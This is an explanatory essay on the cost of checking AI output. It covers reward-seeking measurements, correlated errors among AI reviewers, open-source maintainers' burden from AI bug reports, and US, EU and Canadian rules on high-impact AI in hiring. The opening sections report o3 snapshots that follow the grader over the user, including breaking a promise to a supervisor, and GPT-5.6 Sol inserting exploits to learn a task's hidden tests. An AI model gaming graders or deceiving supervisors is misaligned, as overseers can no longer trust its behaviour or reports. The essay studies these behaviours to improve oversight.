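This training may teach a model a more general habit, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the user asked for. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the user asked for.

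The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore put the two in conflict. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automated grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other set swapped the preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

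gap = (share of programs in style f when the grader prefers f) − (share in style f when leadership prefers f).

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The documents include leadership's opposing preference to rule out another explanation. If they had mentioned only the grader, a model might have adopted the grader's style to please users, on the assumption that they liked it too.

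Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the job. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

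| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. A tester who saw only the 9% would have thought this snapshot was more honest than the early one.

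The figures don't show how often current products cheat. The o3 model dates from 2025, these snapshots are not the version that OpenAI released, and the researchers planted the beliefs themselves. The rise during training was clear on only two of the four main coding evaluations. But the method seems to measure the right thing. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies it to a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

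The paper also describes less artificial behaviour. In an outside evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests.

Teams that use AI to write code can keep some of their tests where the AI can neither read nor edit them, and can generate new inputs for each run. Testing one randomly chosen February has about a 76% chance of exposing the faulty calendar function, and testing five chosen independently has a 99.9% chance. This works because the right answer for any month is easy to look up, but many requirements, such as "the page should be easy to use", have no such answer.

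### Code that passes but isn't good enough to keep

Tests can also miss a lot even when nobody is gaming them. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025, most of which had passed a benchmark's automated tests. They didn't know whether an AI or a person had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed.

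That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them the second time. Some of the rejected AI changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Whether bad style counts as an error depends on how the code will be used. It hardly matters in a script that someone will run once and delete, but it matters in code that a project may have to maintain for decades. The same program can therefore be right for one user and wrong for another, and the usual tests will give both users the same result.

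The models had only one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get, and current models are much better, so the rejection rate is probably below half in 2026. But if it were still half, and each review took 20 minutes, maintainers would spend 40 minutes reviewing for each change they accepted, even though running the tests took almost no resources.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict for evaluating AI, because they were written to validate one specific change, not every valid solution. In their experiment, the maintainers looked at AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

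### AI reviewers share mistakes

An AI reviewer can look for faults that nobody wrote a test for, and it costs much less than a maintainer's time. Its usefulness depends on whether it detects the errors made by the AI that wrote the code.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random guesses among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

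Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A team that uses one company's leading model to write code and another company's leading model to review it may get less variety than it hoped for.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure builds on an older one that removes the agreement two models would reach by chance:

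k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

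They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and differences in accuracy didn't fully explain this. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

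Those models are now old, but similar results keep appearing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

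In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference is a poor choice to review its own code. Epoch could tell that the human work was better because its staff did the grading. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more work than running most benchmarks.

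None of these studies measures how often two AI reviewers miss the same bug. Most use multiple-choice questions, and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, in which case the models agreed because they were right. Wrong answers in the key could also help explain why better models seem to make more similar errors, since they would account for a larger share of those models' few remaining errors. An AI code reviewer can also run the program, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgement.

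### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose an AI writes 10,000 changes, of which 500 are wrong, and each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of the wrong ones. One reviewer alone lets 100 through. If each reviewer misses a share m, and k measures how far their misses overlap beyond chance, the share that both miss is

m² + k × m(1 − m).

With m = 0.2, this gives:

| Overlap k | Wrong changes that both reviewers miss |
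|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20 |
| 0.25 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 80 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

If the misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors that got past the first. If k is 0.5, it catches only 40, but the second review may still be worth paying for. If each error costs £100, catching 40 saves £4,000, or 40p for each of the 10,000 changes, minus the cost of repairing the errors. An AI review of a small change may well cost less than that.

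The danger is that the team overestimates what it has bought. It can see the errors that the reviewers catch but not the ones that both miss, so it might estimate the total in the way that biologists estimate a fish population from two catches. If the first reviewer finds A errors, the second finds B, and M errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

AB / M.

Two independent reviewers each find 400 errors, and 320 errors appear on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 400 / 320 = 500, which is correct. The reviewers have found 480 between them, so the team concludes that 20 remain.

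With k at 0.5, each reviewer still finds 400 errors, but 360 appear on both lists, so the estimated total falls to about 444. The reviewers have found 440 different errors, so the team concludes that about four remain, but 60 do. The code looks better when the reviewers miss more of the same errors.

To measure the overlap, somebody has to look for errors in a different way. An experienced programmer could read a random sample of the changes that both AIs approved, or the team could trace later failures back to the changes that caused them. Planted bugs would also help if they resemble those that AI reviewers tend to miss.

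### The sender saves time and the maintainer pays

After the tests and the AI reviewers have checked the code, a person reviews it. In a company, the same employer usually pays both the person who generated the code and the person who reviews it. In an open-source project, a stranger can generate a change or a bug report in minutes and leave a volunteer to check it.

Two well-known software projects changed their rules in early 2026 without banning AI. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January, after its maintainers had spent a lot of time on worthless AI-written reports. This removed a reason to send bad reports. LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, adopted a policy that allows contributors to use AI but requires them to read and review everything it produces before asking a maintainer to look.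 They must also be able to answer questions about the work.

An example shows why both changes make sense. Suppose an AI-written bug report costs the sender £1 to generate and earns £100 if it is valid. Assessing it takes £50 of a maintainer's time, and a valid report is worth £500 to the project after the reward. If a share q of the reports is valid, the sender profits on average when 100q is more than 1, or q is above 1%, but the project gains from reading them only when 500q is more than 50, or q is above 10%.

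Between 1% and 10%, the sender gains and the project loses. At 5%, for example, 20 reports cost the sender £20 and earn £100, while the project spends £1,000 of its maintainers' time to get £500 of value.

If the sender had to spend £9 checking each report before sending it, the sender's threshold would rise to 10% as well. The checking should also remove some bad reports. But a maintainer can't see whether the sender checked a report, just as a court can't tell from a signature whether a lawyer opened the cases. Asking the sender questions helps, though that takes the maintainer's time too, and an AI could write the answers.

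A deposit doesn't depend on trust. If the sender loses £10 for every invalid report, sending pays only when

100q − 1 − 10(1 − q) > 0,

which again means that q has to exceed 10%. The drawback is that a deposit would put off students and other honest beginners, and it would give the project a reason to call valid reports invalid. Removing the reward, as curl did, avoids both problems but also removes an incentive for people who find real flaws.

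### Thousands of security flaws waiting for a fix

As AI improves, a larger share of its reports are valid, but maintainers still have to check and act on them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to look for security flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI reports and now receive good ones.

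By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in about six months but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It said the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate the findings. At that rate of about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the AI found nothing new.

Anthropic then launched a scanner that projects can sign up for, with maintainers checking the findings themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything at once. Unlike maintainers who get unwanted reports, they agreed to do the checking, but the work still moved from a company with a large budget to projects that often have very little money.

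Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided. If each took an hour to assess, he spent 34 hours and confirmed six low-severity vulnerabilities. Curl may be an unusually hard case, because security researchers have been searching its code for years and few easily found flaws are left.

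Anthropic's public ledger of its findings listed 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's total number of findings had grown by 11,813 since early September, and the number of fixes by 15.

The figure of 15 is probably far too low. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck had counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out whatever large companies find and fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that confirmed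 fixes had risen to 629 by the end of November. That is still only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had by then identified in 680 open-source projects.

The 18,000 issues in EconoTimes' headline are ones that Anthropic says had been fixed in its own systems. They outnumber the confirmed fixes in other people's projects by almost 29 to 1. The two kinds of issue may differ a lot in difficulty, and a company can confirm its own fixes more easily. Still, Anthropic controls its own code and pays its own engineers, while each open-source flaw has to wait for someone who may have neither time nor pay. For high- and critical-severity flaws, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027, which will presumably put more pressure on maintainers.

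Finders can make a report easier to check by attaching a program that carries out the attack. They can also attach a proposed fix, but the maintainer then has to decide whether it is correct, fits the project and doesn't break anything else, because code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to keep.

### When producing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini and colleagues expect this shortage of checkers to spread through the whole economy. They model two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly, because computers get cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. This divides work into four zones:

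| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation gets cheaper, work moves from the bottom row to the top. If verification doesn't keep up, a growing share of that work lands in the top right, where a firm can profit from using unchecked output while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the AIs' blind spots overlap. The results on shared errors support the warning, but even a reviewer with overlapping blind spots catches some errors.

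The paper's argument depends on AI reducing the effort of producing work faster than the effort of checking it, which the paper assumes but doesn't measure. In mathematics, checking now takes much less effort because AI translates proofs into a form that software can check. Security flaws seem to fit the prediction better, but the ledger records when someone marks a flaw as fixed, not how many hours the checking took.

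To test Catalini and colleagues' claim properly, researchers would follow one kind of task through several generations of AI, recording the cost of producing an output and the human time needed to catch, say, 95% of the errors. If the checking time fell as fast as the cost of production, the claim would be wrong for that task. They would also have to include tasks whose errors take years to appear, where the claim is strongest and data will be hardest to get.

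Reviewers' total work can grow even if each check takes less effort. If checking one change takes half as long as before, but AI produces ten times as many changes, reviewers need five times as many hours. A rule based only on the effort per check, c, would permit all of these changes, because each is easier to check than before. In practice the reviewers would fall behind or rush, and the detection rate d would fall.

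A permission to use AI for code therefore needs a limit on volume as well as on c, the time needed to check each output. If reviewers have H hours a week, they can properly check at most H/c outputs. For example, a team with 40 hours a week and half-hour reviews can accept at most 80 changes. If AI produces 400, tests and AI reviewers can help choose the most promising 80, and the other 320 should wait or be discarded. The volume limit could also apply to each outside contributor, though a determined one could evade it by opening several accounts.

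Alternatively, somebody could pay for more checking. In a company, the department that runs the AI could fund the reviewers' hours from its own budget, which would give it a reason to stop generating code that nobody needs. In open source, the companies whose models find the flaws could pay people to check and fix them. But a new reviewer may need months to learn a project well enough to judge its code, so the project would still need a limit in the meantime.

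## US federal hiring: a rule based on importance with an exit for independent review

Federal agencies also have too few reviewers to check everything AI could produce for them when they hire staff. A government-wide rule restricts their uses of AI according to their importance. Since August 2026, however, agencies have had official advice on how to take most uses of AI in hiring out of the most restricted class. Whether a use can leave that class depends on whether an official really reviews the evidence.

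### The high-impact class

The rule is a memorandum known as M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, calls an AI use high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

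- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information

An important subject such as hiring is therefore not enough to make an AI high-impact. An AI is high-impact if its output determines whether an applicant is eligible for a job, but one that reminds an official to ask the applicant for a missing page probably isn't, because the reminder isn't the basis for any decision about the applicant.

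Agencies must treat an AI use in any of 15 categories as high-impact unless an official documents why it isn't. The categories are safety-critical infrastructure; robots and vehicles that could injure people; weapons and active defence; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; the design of equipment whose failure would be dangerous; healthcare; security at government buildings; sanctions and trade controls; limits on protected speech; law enforcement; risk assessments of foreign nationals; biometric identification in public places; benefits and other critical services; federal employment; and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision.

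An agency with a high-impact use has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the person accepting the risk signs.
3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
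7. Let users and the public comment on the AI.

Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency follows the practices where feasible.

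The definition does not depend on how easily the output can be checked. Vought adds that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

### Which reviews count

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, thought agencies were applying this definition too broadly. OPM's chief information officer, Starr, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that many agencies treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr partly blames incentives, because a personnel officer who tries AI risks accusations of misuse, while others benefit from faster hiring.

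OPM's director, Kupor (2026), explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* how agencies can keep an AI use out of the high-impact class. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work. Human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use. The official's own review has to supply the justification. If officials simply approve what the AI recommends, the use stays in the high-impact class, even if a human signs every decision.

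The aviation rule has a similar exit, since a tool needs no qualification if engineers verify its output. Neither exit depends on how much effort the check takes. An agency can leave the high-impact class as long as somebody does the review, whether it takes a minute or a day.

Kupor applies the test to common uses of AI in hiring, including these three:

| Use of AI | What the official must do | When the use is high-impact |
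|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | Review, revise and adopt the text, checking it against federal job standards | The official adopts the draft without a substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés against minimum qualifications | Read the whole application package, decide from it, and justify the decision by citing it | Officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the package |
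| Scoring candidates | Do the same, certify the scoring plan, and confirm that each score follows from the plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace a score or review how the AI arrived at it |

Checking a job announcement is worth the effort because one review covers everyone who applies. A mistake also affects everyone, so an invented degree requirement could put off hundreds of qualified people. Kupor also wants officials to validate AI-drafted interview questions and qualification requirements against the job's actual duties before using them.

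Screening requires a separate judgement for each applicant. The AI's output must identify the documents behind each determination, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must also establish the AI's accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, especially for decisions that would remove an applicant. Sampling can't replace reading each package, because Kupor requires both.

How easily an official can check an AI's score depends largely on the scoring plan. If the plan awards ten points for three years of supervising staff, the official can quickly confirm that the AI cited the right line of the résumé. But when the ten points are for a persuasive essay, the official can trace the score to the essay and still have no easy way to tell whether it deserved eight. Officials may review a summary of how the AI derived a score, but they still have to consider the whole application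 package.

Kupor's advice is OPM's interpretation, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency remains responsible for its own decisions. Leaving the class doesn't remove an agency's duties under other laws, such as verifying that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly and are accessible to people with disabilities.

### What the exit costs for 200 applications

Suppose an agency receives 200 applications for a job and an official has to decide who meets the minimum qualifications. Without AI, reading each application takes 12 minutes and writing the reasons for the decision takes three. An AI could summarise each application, propose a decision and draft the reasons. The official could then still read every application, or read only the summaries and a random sample of 40 full applications.

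| Method | Time per application | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human review without AI | 15 minutes | 50 hours | none |
| AI summary plus full review | 1 minute for the summary, 12 for the package, 1 for the reasons | 46 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| AI with sampled review | 1 minute for the summary and 1 for the reasons, plus 12 for each of the 40 sampled packages | 14 hours 40 minutes | 35 hours 20 minutes |

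Only full review takes the AI out of the high-impact class. With sampled review, the official decides 160 applications from the AI's output alone. If the agency chooses full review, it gives up 32 of the 35 hours that AI could have saved, because checking whether an applicant qualifies means redoing most of the original work.

The result depends on the assumed times. If the AI's references to the documents cut the reading from 12 minutes to nine, full review saves a useful 13 hours 20 minutes, but sampled review would save over 37 hours. In the original example, having a second official read 20 packages for quality assurance takes four hours, more than the full review saved, though an agency could spread that work over several rounds of hiring.

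Something similar has happened in federal hiring without AI. In pooled hiring, agencies share a list of candidates whom one of them has already screened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* reports that agencies didn't trust screening they hadn't run themselves. OPM's guidance also required them to verify that the original criteria suited the job they were filling. This verification became a second screening, and agencies that screened candidates two or three times did more work than if each had started from scratch.

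The agency could get part of the saving by checking acceptances and rejections differently. If the AI marks an applicant as having the required licence and highlights the line, the official can confirm it almost immediately. If the AI finds no licence, the official has to look through the whole package. Suppose the AI marks 80 applicants for acceptance and 120 for rejection. Full review of the rejections takes 28 hours. Reviewing the acceptances takes another 5 hours 20 minutes, at four minutes each, including two to check the highlighted lines. The total saving is 16 hours 40 minutes.

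This puts the effort where a mistake is hardest to undo, since a later interview may expose an unqualified candidate but can't help a qualified one who never reaches it. But it probably doesn't meet Kupor's conditions for leaving the class, which require the official to consider the whole package in every case.

Staying in the class may therefore be better for a large agency. If the seven minimum practices take 320 hours to set up, sampled review makes up that time after ten rounds, because it saves 32 hours more per round than full review. Continued monitoring and appeals would delay this somewhat. An agency that hires twice a year would probably do better with full review or no AI.

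The time saved also has to justify the additional errors. If the AI is wrong about four of the 200 applicants, a sample of 40 will include fewer than one of those errors on average. Even a sample with no errors could miss about a dozen wrong decisions in the round. The agency would need good evidence from earlier testing before it relied on sampled review.

### Who checks that an official did the review

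An agency that wants both the exit and the full saving has a reason to describe a quick approval as an independent review. Kupor's model paperwork partly addresses this by committing the agency to reconsider its decision if audits show that the review isn't working as documented. An auditor could start by checking how long the reviews took. If an official got through 200 packages in seven hours, or about two minutes each, the official can't have read them all. Slow work is less conclusive, because someone who has already seen the AI's recommendation may read the whole package and still miss the AI's mistake.

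Agencies were already using the phrase "principal basis" to exclude uses from the high-impact class before OPM issued its advice. The government's 2025 inventory contained 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts another 110 that were in a category presumed to be high-impact but that agencies had ruled were not. Agencies had excluded about one in five of these 555 uses.

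The share of AI uses classed as high-impact also varied by agency. It was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, while FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports only two of nearly 450 at the Department of Health and Human Services. The health department had presumed 13 other uses to be high-impact but then decided they weren't, including a tool that extracts information about the parents of separated migrant children. Its list of presumed high-impact uses left out a planned tool that would "do the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships.

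These figures don't show that the health department misclassified anything. Extracting a parent's name from a notice is different from deciding where a child will live, but a wrong name could still delay a family's reunion, and outsiders can't easily judge whether someone would catch the error. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, complained that the department's published justifications were only two sentences long. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision. These summaries would be more useful if they included how long officials spend on each case and how often they disagree with the AI.

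When the April 2026 deadline arrived, some agencies reclassified their tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy moved two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the class. That may well be right for general office work, but an official could also ask a general assistant to shortlist job applicants. Few agencies used waivers, which is unsurprising because a waiver requires a report to OMB and an annual renewal. To reclassify a tool, an agency only has to document its reasons, publish a summary and give OMB the details on request.

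Anex-Ries finds OPM's advice generally helpful because it gives agencies clear instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he objects that an AI can summarise an applicant's record and recommend a decision without being subject to the minimum practices. Kupor would answer that the AI is exempt only when the official's own review justifies the decision. The disagreement is about whether officials who have read a recommendation can still review the record independently. An agency could measure this by planting known errors in some summaries, as airports test screeners with images of prohibited items.

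### The European and Canadian versions

The European Union's AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, and treats AI intended for them as high-risk, the most strictly regulated class of permitted systems. An employer can't take a résumé-screening tool out of that class by having somebody review its output. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it doesn't change what the system is for.

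Article 6(3) does provide an exit. A provider may declare a listed system not to be high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, which Paul, Weiss, a law firm, summarises:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
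- It prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can't use this exit. Most recruitment tools evaluate individuals from their personal data, so McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that a substantial share of them can't use it. Human involvement may still help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory. An interview-scheduling tool might qualify.

Two of the four conditions concern AI that works on something a person has already done. An official who assesses an application before seeing the AI's opinion can't be swayed by it, which is an advantage over Kupor's test, but the agency saves no time on the assessment.

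The European rule may be simpler to enforce, because a regulator can check what a product is for without finding out how carefully each employer reviews its output. But an employer that reads every application in full faces the same requirements as one that doesn't. A provider that uses the exit also has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

None of this has been tested in practice yet. An amending regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI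 systems* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026, describes its examples as open to revision.

Canada also grades AI by risk. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) describes a federal directive there that requires a transparent risk score and impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions. A score can distinguish minor decisions from grave ones, whereas M-25-21 only classifies each use as high-impact or not.

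### What an average cost leaves out

Instead of using any of these three rules, an institution could choose the option with the lowest expected cost. It would then use sampled review of job applications if that were cheap and accurate enough. But this calculation omits some things that people affected by a decision may reasonably demand.

One is the chance to appeal. An appeal is partly another check, and often an easy one. An applicant who learns that the AI overlooked her engineering degree can spot the error immediately and has good reason to report it. The formula can include that benefit as a higher detection rate d, but it can't include her claim to a hearing, which she has even if appeals cost more than they save. French law recognizes such a claim. Schneier on Security explains that a 2016 law requires the French government to notify people when it automates an administrative decision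 about them, and to let them appeal to a human.

In the United States, M-25-21 similarly requires agencies to offer human review and appeal for high-impact uses of AI, but the requirement no longer applies once a use leaves that class. Kupor tells agencies to keep existing ways of challenging an eligibility decision open, but creates no new ones. An applicant who doesn't know that AI was involved may not know what to challenge.

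Accountability is a related demand. Suppose one AI tool delays each of 200 applicants, at a loss of $50 each, while another handles 199 of them perfectly and wrongly excludes one, who loses $10,000. The total harm is the same, but the excluded applicant can ask why she bore all of it, and citing a low average doesn't answer her question. Somebody has to be able to explain the decision in her case and correct it.

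A European Commission method for researchers with EU funding avoids this kind of averaging. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, using four levels rather than numerical scores. A benefit to one right therefore can't hide serious damage to another. However, an institution can't tell from the ratings how much to spend on reducing a risk.

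Group bias is even harder to fit into the formula, because it can exist when no single output is wrong. Suppose the 200 applicants include 100 from each of two groups. In each group, 30 clearly qualify, 50 clearly don't, and 20 are borderline, meaning reasonable officials could accept or reject them. The AI accepts 15 of the borderline applicants from one group and five from the other, so 45% of the first group pass and 35% of the second. An official who reads every package may still find each decision defensible, and the measured error rate p would then be zero.

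Even comparing the two groups might not settle the matter after one round. With 100 applicants in each, a gap of ten percentage points would arise by chance more than one time in ten. If the same gap persisted over five similar rounds, chance would produce it only about once in 800. Careful review of individual files is therefore not enough. Somebody has to know which group each applicant belongs to and collect results across many rounds.

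The high-impact practices make agencies more likely to look for group bias. For high-impact AI, agencies must assess effects on civil rights, monitor for unlawful outcomes and, where applicable, describe what the data contain about legally protected groups. Agencies can also look for bias without the high-impact label. Kupor's table lists using AI to find group bias in completed hiring as generally not high-impact. But an agency that has removed its screening tool from the high-impact category is less obliged to look for bias.

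The checking principle could sensibly be extended to cover group bias by treating the whole set of decisions as one output and checking it for unequal treatment. But an institution would still have to decide which uses justify collecting information about race or disability, and it could hardly make that choice without considering how much the decisions matter to people.

### What importance leaves out

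An importance tier can also impose a lot of work on uses that are easy to check. Hiring is important, but when a tool reports a missing signature in a hiring file, an official can confirm it in seconds. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. Starr makes a similar complaint about American agencies, where applicants wait longer for a job while officials worry about the rules.

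Agencies may still use high-impact AI, as both Kupor and Anex-Ries point out. But a small agency may give up on a useful tool if the safeguards take hundreds of hours to set up. Kupor's exit helps most with uses that are easy to check. For the signature tool, the agency can verify every reported gap and keep almost all of the time saved, though it still can't take the absence of a report as proof that a file is complete. The exit is also available for résumé screening, but using it removes most of the reason to use AI. How easy the output is to check therefore affects which tools are worth using, even though it isn't part of the definition of high-impact AI.

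The opposite problem is that the harm from minor uses can add up. Suppose an agency sends a million routine letters a year, and AI makes mistakes in 1% of them that each waste $20 of somebody's time, for a total harm of $200,000. An AI that wrongly rejected 1% of 200 job applicants, at $10,000 each, would do $20,000 of harm. Yet the hiring tool is high-impact if officials rely on it, while the letter tool may never be, however many letters it writes, because M-25-21 classifies uses by the effect of each decision.

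Reporting rules can make this harder to notice. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually but lets them cover other uses with a form. An agency could count each minor tool's outputs and have someone read a random sample every month. At five minutes a letter, reading 300 letters would take 25 hours and probably turn up about three of the mistakes, enough to show that the tool needs attention.
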